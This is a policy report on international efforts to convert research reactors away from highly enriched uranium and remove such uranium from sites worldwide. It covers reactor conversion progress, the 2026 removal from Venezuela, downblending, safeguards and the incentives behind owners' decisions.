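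A third of the operators also believed that their fuel had become more expensive. In 2014 the manufacturer BWXT estimated that LEU plates for the American high-performance reactors would cost between 5 percent less and 81 percent more to make than HEU plates, depending on the reactor. The estimate left out several costs, including casting the alloy and disposing of waste. The National Academies found that operators of high-performance reactors worldwide were worried about the uncertain price of dense fuel.

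### Small reactors and high-performance reactors

Conversion was easiest at two families of very small reactors, Canada's SLOWPOKE and the Miniature Neutron Source Reactor (MNSR), which China based partly on the SLOWPOKE. An MNSR produces about 30 kilowatts and contains less than 1 kg of HEU. Universities and institutes use MNSRs for training and for identifying the elements in samples. Under a 2010 agreement between the two countries, the United States would pay $1.7 million and build a facility in China for testing LEU cores, and China would pay to convert the reactors it had exported.

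The first MNSR to convert, in Beijing, received a core enriched to 12.5 percent in March 2016. Ghana's followed in 2017 and Nigeria's in 2018. Each reactor needed its own core design because the number of fuel rods varied. In 2021 four MNSRs had yet to convert, in Iran, Pakistan, Syria and the Chinese city of Shenzhen. According to Pomper and colleagues, studies have found that these could also convert without losing performance. The obstacles were political or financial.

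Even among these easy cases, more reactors closed than converted. China built nine MNSRs, and by 2021 three had converted and two had shut down. Canada supplied seven SLOWPOKEs with HEU fuel, and two converted and five shut down. Each core also held little HEU, less than a fifth of the Category I threshold.

The high-performance reactors use far more. The table combines the National Academies' figures for annual HEU shipments with the replacement fuels that Pomper and colleagues reported in 2021.

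| Reactor | Weapon-grade HEU shipped per year | Replacement fuel planned in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| ATR, Idaho | 120 kg | U-Mo foil |
| HFIR, Tennessee | 80 kg | Silicide |
| RHF, Grenoble, France | 55 kg | Silicide |
| FRM II, near Munich, Germany | 38 kg | U-Mo foil |
| BR2, Belgium | 29 kg | Silicide or U-Mo particles |
| MURR, Missouri | 24 kg | U-Mo foil |
| NBSR, Maryland | 13 kg | U-Mo foil |
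| MITR-II, Massachusetts | 8 kg | U-Mo foil |

Together these eight reactors received about 367 kg a year, several hundred times what an MNSR core holds. Converting the small reactors removed HEU from more countries but hardly changed how much weapon-grade uranium factories processed and trucks carried.

The schedule for the hard cases kept slipping. In 2004 the US programme expected to finish all its conversions within nine years, by 2013. In 2014 it expected to need another 21 years, until 2035. This was partly because its list had grown from 105 reactors in 2005 to 200 in 2010, as the National Academies show. The failed fuel tests and manufacturing problems caused much of the remaining delay.

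In 2006, for example, the United States licensed an export of 85.5 kg of HEU for Belgium's BR2 reactor, expecting this supply to last until the reactor converted in about 2010. BR2 did not convert, and further HEU exports followed. Its operator did not submit a safety assessment for LEU fuel to the regulator until 2026, according to gHale's *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (2026). The regulator must still review the assessment and grant a licence.

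FRM II, which opened in 2004 with 93 percent enriched fuel, is further from conversion. Argonne National Laboratory had proposed an LEU design for it eight years before it started up, but its designers combined weapon-grade uranium with dense silicide, a fuel that the US programme had developed so that reactors could use LEU. The replacement fuel must be much denser still. The Bavarian government also demanded that conversion reduce performance by less than 5 percent and leave the structure of the core unchanged. Germany first promised to lower the enrichment to 50 percent by 2010, then postponed this to 2018. World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026) reports that Framatome has made the first plates for the new fuel out of depleted uranium. Depleted uranium contains too little U-235 to run the reactor, so these plates test the manufacturing process.

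American reactors have had delays too. In 2016 the National Academies expected all of them except HFIR to convert by 2029, with HFIR following in 2032. HFIR's curved plates, whose fuel layer varies in thickness, were particularly hard to make from U-Mo foil, and its designers later switched to silicide. By 2021 the plan was to approve fuel for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's reactor in 2024 and convert the reactor a few years later. In December 2025, NNSA was still calling U-Mo a "promising option" for high-performance reactors. The conversion programme may also lose funding. According to the website Legis1, the US budget request for fiscal 2027 concentrates its nonproliferation cuts in two offices, one of which runs the programme.

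### A halfway step

The National Academies proposed that high-performance reactors reduce the danger by using less enriched fuel until a denser fuel allowed them to move to LEU. Most could switch within about five years to existing silicide fuel enriched to between 30 and 45 percent. FRM II was a possible exception because it would have needed 50 to 60 percent.

A weapon made from 45 percent enriched uranium takes about 3.4 times as much material as one made from 93 percent, while a reactor running on 45 percent fuel needs about twice as much uranium a year. A year's fuel would therefore contain enough material for about 41 percent fewer weapons. At 20 percent enrichment, the weapon takes 13.6 times as much material and the reactor uses 4.4 times as much, so the reduction is about 68 percent. Converting to 45 percent fuel first would achieve about three-fifths of that reduction much sooner.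 The National Academies estimated that this step could avoid shipping 3.4 tons of weapon-grade uranium over 17 years.

This calculation understates the value of going all the way to LEU, because it counts only the mass of uranium and leaves out how impractical it is to make a weapon from LEU. An intermediate step would also require operators to license two new fuels instead of one. But the main argument against such a step, that LEU would soon be ready for every reactor, had already proved wrong once. The US programme considered 45 percent fuel around 1980 and had largely dropped it for that reason by the end of the decade.

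### Reconciling the counts

World Nuclear News reports that, by the IAEA's count, 71 reactors have been converted, 28 have been shut down, and 72 still use HEU. The American count reached 111 with Kyoto's assembly. It is larger because it combines conversions with shutdowns and includes a few plants that make medical isotopes.

Pomper and colleagues list the 107 facilities in the American tally as of February 2021. Of these, 71 are converted reactors, 32 are reactors that shut down without converting and four are isotope plants. These figures count one Russian facility, PhS-5, as shut down, as the National Academies do, although the list has it as converted. The IAEA also counts 71 conversions, but 28 shutdowns rather than 32. Leaving out four closures from 2019 or later removes the difference, so the two tallies appear to cover the same reactors at different dates. NNSA had added four more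 facilities by December 2025, including Kyoto's.

| Period | Converted | Shut down without converting | Shutdowns as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2004 | 39 | Not counted | – |
| 2004–2008 | 18 | 6 | 25 percent |
| 2009–2014 | 9 | 19 | 68 percent |
| 2015–February 2021 | 5 | 7 | 58 percent |

Shutdowns make up 31 percent of the 103 reactors, but 65 percent of those added since 2009. By then the programme had converted many of the reactors that could use existing fuels. The 31 percent figure is too low to reflect the full contribution of closures, because the programme did not count shutdowns before 2004. At least 11 of the converted reactors also closed later.

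According to the National Academies, very few of the shutdowns resulted from efforts to reduce HEU. Some reactors had become obsolete, in part because computer models could do their work, while others had no remaining purpose or cost too much to run. Nearly half of the shutdowns between 2009 and 2014 were in Russia. Whatever the reason, closing a reactor reduces the risk of theft once its fuel is gone, but the total of 111 does not show whether the fuel is gone. In 2016 the National Academies recommended reporting conversions and shutdowns separately, along with how much HEU remained at the sites.

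### Reactors that still use HEU

The IAEA's figure of 72 reactors still using HEU probably dates from around 2015, since experts at a joint meeting for the National Academies' study agreed on the same number. Pomper and colleagues counted more than 80 in 2021. Their list includes more pulse reactors, but it also repeats two reactors and includes several that had closed, so the true total was somewhat lower.

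Russia has the most civilian reactors that use highly enriched uranium by any count. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies counted 32 in 2019, more than 40 percent of the world's total. Pomper and colleagues counted 43 facilities, more than half the total, mainly because their list includes about a dozen Russian pulse reactors instead of three. About half a dozen Russian reactors had shut down since 2016. Engineering is not the main obstacle to converting Russia's reactors. Between 2010 and 2013, Russian and American specialists studied six of them and found that all could be converted. Only one, a small reactor in Moscow called ARGUS, was converted, in 2014.

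New projects have added to demand for HEU. Russia's PIK, a powerful research reactor near St Petersburg, began generating power in February 2021. France has been building the Jules Horowitz Reactor to test materials and produce medical isotopes. Its designers planned to use low-enriched U-Mo fuel, but it was not ready, so they decided to start with silicide fuel enriched to 27 percent. The French atomic energy commission has promised to convert the reactor later. Russia restarted HEU production in 2012 and delivered HEU fuel for an experimental fast reactor in China in 2019.

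Space reactors could have become another source of demand for HEU. In 2018 NASA tested a small reactor that needed about 30 kg of weapon-grade uranium to produce one kilowatt of electricity. A version using LEU would have weighed about twice as much. A US directive in December 2020 limited the use of HEU in space to missions that would not be viable without it. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) reports that the US government has since allocated uranium enriched to less than 20 percent for NASA's planned nuclear-powered mission to Mars.

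## How the uranium was removed and what happened to it

Converting or closing a reactor ends its demand for highly enriched uranium (HEU), but the old fuel stays on site until someone removes it. Venezuela's RV-1 research reactor shut down in 1991 and still held HEU at the start of 2026. Removing it took a few months.

### From a closed reactor to South Carolina

The RV-1 reactor stood at a research institute 15 km southwest of Caracas and ran for three decades on American and British fuel. *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026), by IPFM, an international panel of independent nuclear experts, reports that the United States took back 54 spent fuel assemblies in October 1998 and two more in November 1999. The American programme covered fuel the United States had supplied, and the British fuel stayed behind. The inventory in the DOE Office of Environmental Management's *SRS Supports NNSA in Landmark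 Venezuelan Fuel Receipt Mission* (2026) lists 20 British assemblies, along with two American fuel plates and six small pieces called coupons, so the earlier shipments had also left a little American material.

According to Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026), the political opening came in January 2026, when the Trump administration ousted and arrested President Nicolás Maduro. The US energy secretary brought up the fuel during a visit in February. In March, a team from the contractor that runs the Savannah River Site, a US government nuclear complex in South Carolina, went to inspect the reactor and find out what equipment was there, whether everything would fit, and which permits both countries would require. Meanwhile, staff at Savannah River retrained operators and prepared the equipment for receiving the fuel.

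American and Venezuelan specialists removed 13.5 kg of uranium from the reactor less than six weeks after the first site visit, according to NNSA (2026). They packed it into a spent fuel cask, a shielded container supplied by the United States. Savannah River staff surveyed the radiation and checked that the documents met their site's rules for accepting fuel. The Venezuelan military then guarded the cask as it travelled about 100 miles by road to Puerto Cabello, according to World Nuclear News' *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from Venezuela*. BBC Mundo's *Por qué Venezuela llegó a tener uranio altamente enriquecido* identifies the ship that collected it as the Pacific Egret.

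The ship belonged to the British carrier Nuclear Transport Solutions. Shanks (2026), in *Nuclear Decommissioning Authority and Nuclear Transport Solutions Project*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, explained that commercial insurance and the American law on nuclear accidents left some of the liability for the voyage uncovered. The British government covered this gap with an indemnity of up to £10 billion and told the chairs of two parliamentary committees in confidence. Both the United States and the IAEA had asked for Britain's help, and the IAEA was acting on a request from Venezuela's "de facto authorities".

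The cask reached the United States in early May. A Savannah River team surveyed it again at the port of Charleston, and it continued by road to a storage area at the site. The fuel was still there in late June. A chemical plant called H Canyon was due to recover the HEU and turn it into HALEU, enriched to less than 20 percent, for new reactors. The HEU was out of Venezuela but had not yet been made unusable in a weapon.

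The operation cleared Venezuela of highly enriched uranium, but the stock posed little danger because it was much less than a bomb requires. The fuel was enriched to just above 20 percent, so 13.5 kg contained about 2.7 kg of U-235, roughly half the Category I threshold and a ninth of a significant quantity. Based on the National Academies' figures for how much uranium a weapon takes, the stock was equivalent to about 1 kg of weapon-grade uranium.

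NNSA's administrator said that the teams had finished in months what would normally have taken years. It helped that nobody was using the fuel, the British ship already existed, and Savannah River had long experience of receiving spent fuel. The speed suggests that the uranium did not stay in Caracas for 35 years because of engineering problems.

### Three streams of material

NNSA sorts the HEU it has removed into three categories, largely by who supplied it. Pomper and colleagues obtained the agency's totals in March 2021. The totals cover only HEU, and they include material that owners downblended as well as material that left the country.

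| Stream | HEU removed or downblended by March 2021 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US-origin | 1,633.5 kg | 24.0 percent |
| Russian-origin | 2,282.3 kg | 33.5 percent |
| "Gap" material | 2,894.8 kg | 42.5 percent |
| Total | 6,810.6 kg | 100 percent |

Most US-origin fuel was already spent when it was returned. In an October 2008 list of its work since 2004, NNSA recorded more than 280 kg returned in spent fuel from ten countries, including Australia, Japan and Romania.

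Russian-origin fuel went to Russia, and the United States paid for much of the work. Fresh and spent fuel travelled separately. By October 2008, nine shipments of fresh fuel had carried 350 kg of HEU and eight shipments of spent fuel had carried 318 kg. The quantities varied widely. A single shipment from Rossendorf, in the former East Germany, carried 268 kg, more than the programme had removed in total until then, while Bulgaria's spent fuel held 6.5 kg. One country could need many shipments. Uzbekistan sent back fresh fuel in 2004 and 63 kg in four loads of spent fuel in 2006, and still had HEU to return years later.

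Gap material is whatever the other two programmes did not cover. In 2008 it was about 145 kg of fresh American HEU from Canada, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, because the existing American programme was for spent fuel. By 2021 gap material had grown about twentyfold and become the largest stream, and NNSA described it as coming from "other countries". In 2016 Britain agreed to send nearly 700 kg to the United States, a record transfer equal to a tenth of the overall 2021 total. The category was needed because removing only one country's exports can leave HEU at a site even after two visits, as with the British assemblies in Venezuela.

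In May 2026 NNSA reported a total of more than 7,350 kg since 1996, but this figure includes plutonium. World Nuclear News reported the same month that the IAEA's total for HEU alone was more than 6,930 kg. If the IAEA is continuing the tally that Pomper and colleagues published, the HEU total grew by only about 120 kg in five years, and the average fell from around 270 kg a year between 1996 and 2021 to below 25 kg a year since. More than 30 kg of the recent increase came from three Japanese sites in 2022.

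The slowdown looks likely to last. NNSA's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* set a target of 20 kg of nuclear material for the year. The agency asked for more money for removals, partly to cover higher shipping costs and partly to fund a large exercise with its mobile facilities. These are transportable workshops, one for uranium and one for plutonium, with specialist teams who can measure, stabilise and pack material in countries that lack the equipment.

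### Countries cleared and HEU remaining

By March 2021, NNSA counted 33 countries and Taiwan as entirely clear of HEU. According to *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026), from NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security, no other country had cleared its civilian HEU for eight years when experts met in Oslo in March 2026. Venezuela cleared its own within weeks of the meeting. It would be the 34th country unless NNSA had already counted it by mistake. NNSA may have done so, since Pomper and colleagues mistakenly described Latin America as clear in 2021.

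Other counts use different rules. NTI counts 25 countries that have removed all their HEU or separated plutonium over the past two decades, and 24 that still have weapons-usable material. In 2018 its representative Laura Holgate said 21 countries held HEU, down from 50, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *In the News* (2018). The later count of 24 is probably higher at least partly because it also covers plutonium.

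Ukraine gave up its last HEU in 2012. NTI points out that any facilities still holding it could since have been caught up in the war with Russia. No count of thefts would reflect this benefit, and nobody planning the removals could have relied on it.

The amount of civilian HEU that remains is harder to establish. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that the world had about 1,240 tons of unirradiated HEU at the start of 2025, of which about 1,100 tons was in weapons or available for them. The other 140 tons included fuel reserved for research reactors, naval fuel, and American HEU awaiting downblending, so it does not measure civilian stocks. Pomper and colleagues put civilian HEU at "dozens of tons" in 2021, which is consistent with the National Academies' figure of 60 tons for 2015.

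Only about 4 tons of the unirradiated HEU was in countries without nuclear weapons, where most of the removals took place. The removal programmes have taken away more than that, but the amounts are not directly comparable because the removals include spent fuel and material from Britain. Spent fuel can add a lot to what remains. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) shows that Germany's declaration includes 0.42 tons of HEU in research reactors and 0.94 tons in stored spent fuel. France, which has nuclear weapons, declared almost 5.4 tons of civilian HEU, more than all the unirradiated HEU in countries without them.

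Reactors also still need new HEU fuel. NNSA's budget request for fiscal 2026 proposed ending the programme to convert six American high-performance reactors and using the remaining money to close it down. According to the National Academies' figures, five of these reactors together received about 245 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, about twelve times the fiscal 2026 target for removals abroad.

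### Downblending as a form of disposal

Moving HEU puts it behind better guards, but downblending changes what it is. A plant mixes the HEU with uranium that contains less U-235. If the diluting material is natural uranium, at about 0.7 percent, the amount needed for each kilogram of HEU is:

(starting enrichment − target enrichment) ÷ (target enrichment − 0.7)

Diluting 1 kg of uranium from 93 percent to 19.75 percent takes 3.8 kg of natural uranium and yields 4.8 kg of HALEU. Diluting it to 5 percent, about the level of ordinary power reactor fuel, takes 20.5 kg. The Venezuelan uranium needs very little. If it were at 20.5 percent, adding about 40 grams of natural uranium per kilogram would bring it below the 20 percent threshold for highly enriched uranium.

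The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a thief would need an enrichment plant, not just a chemistry laboratory, to reverse the mixing. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. The figures in the table come from the standard formula, assuming the plant's waste contains 0.3 percent U-235.

| Starting material | Amount needed for 1 kg at 93 percent | Separative work units needed |
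|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 226 kg | 200 |
| LEU at 5 percent | 20 kg | 58 |
| HALEU at 19.75 percent | 4.8 kg | 20 |

For a state with an enrichment plant, HALEU already has nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade done, so blending down to 5 percent is a much stronger barrier than stopping at HALEU. But the United States now wants HALEU. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) presents the downblending of surplus HEU as a source of fuel for American companies developing new reactors. The agency expects to have supplied almost seven tons of HALEU, from this and other sources, by the end of fiscal 2027. This demand also gives the United States its own reason to accept foreign material. In March 2026 it received 1.7 tons of HALEU from a closed Japanese reactor, the largest international uranium shipment its removal office had ever made. None of this counts towards the HEU totals.

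Owners can also downblend uranium without sending it abroad. Norway plans to treat its remaining HEU with a mobile American system that melts the material and turns it into a waste form for storage or burial. This avoids shipping weapons-usable material by sea, and NNSA can still include the uranium in its total because it counts material whose disposal it has confirmed.

Plutonium has no equally convenient treatment, because it has no plentiful isotope that can dilute it as U-238 dilutes highly enriched uranium. The United States had been diluting surplus plutonium with other substances for disposal, but IPFM reports that the US government ended this programme in May 2025 and offered the plutonium to industry.

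### Checking that the material has gone

Uranium is easier to check than a computer file because a fuel assembly in South Carolina cannot also be in Caracas. IAEA inspections rely on this. A country without nuclear weapons normally declares all its nuclear material, and the operator of each site keeps an inventory. Inspectors check the inventory by counting fuel assemblies and reading their serial numbers, weighing fresh material, and using radiation detectors to confirm its enrichment. They may also seal containers so that they can tell at the next visit whether anyone has opened them. When material crosses a border, the sender and the receiver both report the transfer, and their reports should match.

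In Venezuela the IAEA kept the uranium under safeguards, its system of accounting and inspection, throughout the operation. Its staff served as observers, according to UK Defence Journal. The 20 assemblies, two plates and six coupons are easy to count, but their exact U-235 content is harder to determine because nobody can weigh the uranium inside irradiated fuel without taking it apart. Operators calculate the U-235 content from the fuel's original contents and the reactor's operating history. Counting the items can therefore confirm that the fuel has left even if the figure in kilograms is slightly wrong.

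None of this proves that a country has no other HEU. Inspectors can verify that a declared inventory has fallen to zero, but they need access and cooperation to look for undeclared material. For example, UN News' *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog* (2025) reported in June that Iran's lack of cooperation was preventing independent verification. The IAEA knew of more than 400 kg of Iranian HEU, but its director general said that it could not provide assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful. Iran had enriched this uranium itself, so there was no foreign supplier to take it back.

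NTI notes that Venezuela was not publicly known to have weapons-usable material. But the IAEA was continuing existing safeguards during the removal, so its inspectors evidently knew about the fuel. The inspection system had worked, but outside experts were relying on incomplete public information, so their tallies of cleared countries could contain similar errors.

Public accounting is weak for larger holders too. Governments that report civilian plutonium to the IAEA each year can also report their HEU, but IPFM's summary for 2024 has HEU figures from only Germany, France and Britain. Russia, which has the most civilian reactors using HEU, reported only its plutonium. China has filed no report for any year since 2016. International inspectors cover the roughly 4 tons of HEU in countries without nuclear weapons and another 3.8 tons in France. The other 94 percent of the 140 tons outside weapons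 programmes has no international monitoring. Even a conscientious owner may be unable to account for every kilogram at a plant that handles uranium in bulk.

Removal can also end international inspection of HEU. In a country without nuclear weapons, the material is under IAEA safeguards. Once it arrives in the United States or Russia, it generally joins stocks that no international body monitors, and outsiders have to trust the receiving government to guard it and blend it down. Removal may still be worthwhile for preventing theft if the destination is secure, but it gives outsiders less assurance that the material will never return to military use.

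Promises about such material have not always lasted. France has said that it will use material from weapons it dismantled in the 1990s to make new ones if necessary, and in October 2025 Russia formally left an agreement on disposing of weapons plutonium. A government that has declared HEU surplus can reverse that declaration in a day, but if a plant has already blended the HEU down, the government would have to enrich it again.

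## Why some owners gave up their uranium and others refused

Bunn and Harrell point out that owners took part in the removal programmes voluntarily, so each removal of highly enriched uranium (HEU) depended on whether the owner saw an advantage in it. The exception was Iraq, where the United Nations removed the HEU after the 1991 Gulf War. The fear of nuclear terrorism that drove American policy was rarely enough to persuade owners. Potter and Nurick, in *The Hard Cases*, quote a senior Ukrainian diplomat who said that proliferation was "not the number one problem" for a country with pressing economic troubles. American officials had to find out what else an owner wanted, which was often something other than money.

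### Payment in Kazakhstan

In August 1993 a car mechanic in Kazakhstan told a customer, the American diplomat Andrew Weber, about a stock of highly enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgy Plant. *Global Cleanout* (Bleek, 2004) reports that senior Kazakh officials had apparently approved the message. The plant held about 600 kg of weapon-grade uranium. It had made fuel for Soviet submarines but seems to have stopped in the 1980s. An American physicist who visited in early 1994 reported that the uranium was "protected by a good padlock". Russia did not want the uranium back, and Kazakh officials, who doubted that they could guard it properly, asked the United States for help.

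The State Department at first decided to pay no more than the uranium's market value. "What market are you talking about?" asked Vladimir Shkolnik, the head of Kazakhstan's atomic energy agency. One American official took this as a reference to the black market. The United States offered $16,000 per kilogram and Kazakhstan asked for about $25,000, valuing the whole stock at roughly $10 million to $15 million. Kazakhstan received between $30 million and $40 million, including more than $20 million of aid in kind. The exact figure is secret at Kazakhstan's request.

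That is $50,000 or more per kilogram, at least twice the asking price. But the United States had intended to pay for much of the aid anyway, such as better transport for Kazakh border forces, so the uranium itself cost it less than that.

Money does not fully explain Kazakhstan's decision. American aircraft flew the uranium out in November 1994, but the two governments did not settle the compensation until the following spring, so Kazakhstan gave up its main leverage before it had a final deal. William Perry and Ashton Carter, who were running the operation from the Pentagon, attributed this trust to earlier American help with dismantling Soviet weapons. Their own department had provided that help, which gave them a reason to think well of it, but the order of events supports their explanation.

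Some American officials worried that paying Kazakhstan would encourage every other owner to demand money. Others saw no harm in having more willing sellers. Potter and Nurick report that soon after the Kazakh operation, Ukraine asked about removing its own HEU, but the United States was reluctant to start another operation because the first had caused so much conflict between American agencies. Ukraine kept its HEU until 2012.

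### A private foundation pays at Vinca

The Vinca Institute, outside Belgrade in what was then Yugoslavia, had 48 kg of unused uranium enriched to 80 percent, barely enough for one bomb of the simplest type. Its main reactor had been out of use since 1984. The institute was more worried about a pool of decaying spent fuel. When its scientists described the pool at a meeting in 1995, an IAEA official thought it "a horror story". The spent fuel was a safety problem, but most of it was low-enriched and so of little use to a bomb-maker. The Americans wanted to remove the unused uranium, while the Yugoslavs wanted help with the spent fuel.

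Nothing happened while Slobodan Milošević was in power. *Project Vinca* (Bleek, 2003) recounts how the State Department official Debra Cagan put together an offer to the new government after Milošević's arrest in April 2001. Her colleagues regarded cleaning up spent fuel as outside their mandate. In July she asked NTI, a private foundation that the media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn had started that January, to commit $5 million within a week. Turner first asked why the government couldn't pay. Nunn explained, and the foundation agreed.

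Formal talks began in February 2002. The American negotiators offered $700,000 for the fresh fuel and had instructions not to discuss the foundation's money. Dragan Domazet, the Serbian science minister, said he could not take the offer to his superiors without a wider package, and the talks stalled after two days. Laura Holgate of NTI flew to Belgrade within days, and the two sides reached an agreement in principle. The State Department still refused to link the two payments formally. Domazet feared Serbia would hand over the fuel and then lose its leverage, so the negotiators drew up roughly parallel sets of documents.

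A non-American participant in the last round of talks, in July, recalled an implied threat to withhold other US aid unless the fuel left the following month. The US embassy also promised to organise a donors' conference for the spent fuel and to help Vinca's scientists visit the United States. Before dawn on 22 August, 1,200 armed guards protected three convoys, two of them decoys, and the uranium flew to Russia.

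| Payer | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Fresh fuel and some transport costs | $720,000 |
| State Department | Hire of casks and the flight to Russia | $467,000 |
| State Department | Separating the uranium from the aluminium in the fuel | $912,000 |
| Energy Department | Downblending in Russia | about $400,000 |
| NTI | Spent fuel, waste and reactor decommissioning at Vinca | $5 million |
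| IAEA | The same work at Vinca | about $2 million |

Almost three-quarters of the $9.5 million was for problems other than the fresh HEU. The fuel had no commercial value, because extracting and diluting the uranium cost about $1.3 million, nearly twice what the State Department had paid for the fuel. The contract described the payment as covering packaging and removal, because officials did not want to set a market price.

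The government could probably have paid for the rest, although the State Department said at the time that it lacked the authority. Officials later told Bleek that one of the department's funds could be used regardless of any other law, but they disagreed about whether spent fuel was a proper use of it. One said that the government could certainly have paid, but probably not in time. Officials also did not want the United States to become responsible for other countries' spent fuel. The foundation's money was useful because it came quickly and set no precedent for the government.

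Serbia had to wait for much of what it had bargained for. A year later, the IAEA had spent only about $500,000 at Vinca, the donors' conference had not taken place, and American officials were telling the Serbs that their spent fuel was not necessarily a high priority. The irradiated HEU did not leave until late 2010. Owners elsewhere could reasonably have concluded that they should keep their uranium until the other side had met its commitments.

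### Replacing what the uranium provided

The simplest replacement for HEU was low-enriched uranium (LEU) fuel. In developing and former communist countries, the Global Threat Reduction Initiative supplied this fuel, worth about $15,000 per kilogram, free to reactors that converted. It also paid to pack, ship and dispose of the old HEU. The offer suited operators who wanted to keep their reactors running, but some institutes valued their HEU for other reasons.

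The Kharkiv Institute of Physics and Technology in Ukraine had up to 75 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Its scientists rarely used the material, and most of those qualified to experiment with it had retired. But Potter and Nurick learned from Ukrainian sources that the uranium gave the institute a special administrative status, which made it harder for the authorities to cut off its electricity over unpaid bills. The uranium also attracted foreign attention and money. The institute's director held a senior post in the National Academy of Sciences, and a government review in 2004 concluded that Ukraine should keep the uranium.

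The United States offered to spend $4 million on a critical assembly (a very low-power reactor for experiments) that would run on LEU. This would have let the institute do similar experiments, but one staff member called the plan a "fantasy" because it was not part of a larger research programme. People in Kharkiv also remembered that in 1998 the United States had persuaded Ukraine to withdraw from a project to build a nuclear reactor in Iran, promising aid and investment for the region. Many residents believed that the help never matched the contracts and jobs they had lost. Ukrainian officials also objected to sending the HEU to Russia, which they did not consider a safer place for it.

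A larger offer succeeded. The United States agreed to help build an accelerator facility at Kharkiv that would produce neutrons for research, and Bunn and Harrell consider this help critical to Ukraine's decision. At a summit in April 2010, Ukraine pledged to give up all its HEU within two years, and it did. Unlike the critical assembly, the facility gave the institute a future as well as equipment. But Ukraine also had a new president, and the American president was now personally involved, as Potter and Nurick had argued would be necessary, so the case doesn't show whether the facility alone would have been enough.

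### Relief from spent fuel and guarding costs

Spent fuel is a burden because someone has to store it safely and eventually dispose of it. Since 1996 the United States has offered to take back the main types of research reactor fuel that it supplied. To qualify, a reactor must already use LEU, or its operator must commit to switching when suitable fuel exists. The offer appealed most to operators who regularly had spent fuel to get rid of. About 5.2 tons of HEU was eligible in 1996, but by 2012 the American programme expected to recover only about a third of it. Other owners were still using their fuel, did not want to pay for its return, or preferred their own disposal plans.

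Owners also have to pay to guard HEU, and Bunn and Harrell think that strict security rules can persuade them to give it up. If the rules require armed guards and strong barriers for HEU but much less for LEU, an owner saves money every year after giving up the HEU. The owner saves little or nothing if the rules are lax or require the same protection for both materials.

American experience fits this argument. In the late 1970s the United States began to require that sites with weapons-usable material be able to defeat a defined set of attackers, called the design basis threat. The number of facilities using HEU and plutonium then fell sharply. The government tightened the requirements after the September 2001 attacks, and the Energy Department began removing weapons-usable material from its own sites. By 2012 it had removed all of the material from Sandia National Laboratory and from dozens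 of buildings elsewhere, and 90 percent of it from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. This saved hundreds of millions of dollars a year in safety and security costs. Only two private facilities still had Nuclear Regulatory Commission licences for Category I amounts of fresh HEU, and both made reactor fuel.

Owners are unlikely to create this incentive for themselves. Bunn observes in *Incentives for Nuclear Security* that most managers will not invest heavily in security unless they have to, because the money could go to the facility's main work. In 2006 Bunn visited a Japanese reactor that had more than 8 kg of separated plutonium, which its staff had never had the funds to use. Guarding it would have cost an American site millions of dollars more a year. In Japan the extra cost was so low that nobody had bothered to move the plutonium to a larger store at the same complex.

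Russian owners had little to save on security by giving up their HEU. When Bunn asked a manager at the Krylov Shipbuilding Institute how much it would save, the manager answered "zero", because Russian rules required the same protection for a site using LEU. At many Russian sites, the interior ministry also paid most of the cost of the guards. Krylov gave up its HEU anyway, with American funding, so an owner can have reasons other than security savings to do so.

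The American reductions are good evidence that guarding costs influence owners' decisions, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The Energy Department owned the laboratories, paid for their security and could order the material to move. Elsewhere each government writes its own security rules, and operators under the laxest rules have the least reason to part with their HEU, even though theft would be easiest at their sites.

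### Conditions on new supplies

In 1992, Congress used America's role as a supplier of HEU by passing the Schumer Amendment, which barred exports for research reactors unless three conditions were met: no suitable LEU fuel was available, such fuel was under development, and the operator promised to switch once it was ready. The same conditions applied to HEU targets, the pieces of uranium that producers irradiate to make medical isotopes. American exports fell to almost nothing.

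This worked best on reactors that needed fresh fuel regularly. Their operators would eventually run out, so they could not refuse to negotiate, as the owner of an idle stock could. The condition also required little of the United States, but it depended on operators having no other supplier and on Congress leaving the law unchanged.

Congress weakened the law in 2005 after heavy lobbying by isotope producers, especially the Canadian company MDS Nordion. It exempted HEU exports to the countries where the largest producers operated. These producers made molybdenum-99, the source of technetium-99m, which hospitals around the world use for about 30 million diagnostic procedures a year, 14 million of them in the United States. Molybdenum-99 loses half its radioactivity in less than three days, so nobody can build up a reserve. The HEU left over from production was often still weapon-grade.

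The producers objected mostly to the cost and disruption. Switching to LEU would raise a reactor operator's costs by 10 to 30 percent and create more waste. But a National Academies committee found no technical obstacle, and estimated that the extra cost of making the isotope would be less than 1 percent of the price of the delivered drug. Patients and hospitals would hardly have noticed the change, but it would have affected a few companies enough to give them a strong reason to lobby.

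South Africa's state-owned producer was the first of the four large isotope producers to switch from HEU, which it decided to do in 2009. A $25 million grant from the United States reduced the cost of switching. According to one account that Bunn and Harrell cite, South African officials also worried that the United States, the largest market, would soon put a tariff on isotopes made with HEU. Bunn and Harrell wanted Congress to go further and either ban imports of these isotopes or charge a fee of 30 to 50 percent of their value. They feared that otherwise Russian isotopes made with HEU, and possibly with state subsidies, could undercut producers who had switched.

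A bill already before Congress proposed ending HEU exports for isotope production after seven years, with an extension if the supply of isotopes made without HEU was too small. Congress passed a version in a defence law signed in January 2013. The ban took effect in January 2022, more than 16 years after the exemption.

### Summits and deadlines

In April 2010 President Barack Obama hosted the first nuclear security summit in Washington. The leaders agreed to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years and to encourage minimising the use of HEU "where technically and economically feasible". That wording let any government decide that a change was not feasible. The meeting was useful in practice because leaders came with specific promises and knew they would meet again in Seoul in 2012. Ukraine and Mexico promised to clear their territory of weapons-usable material by then.

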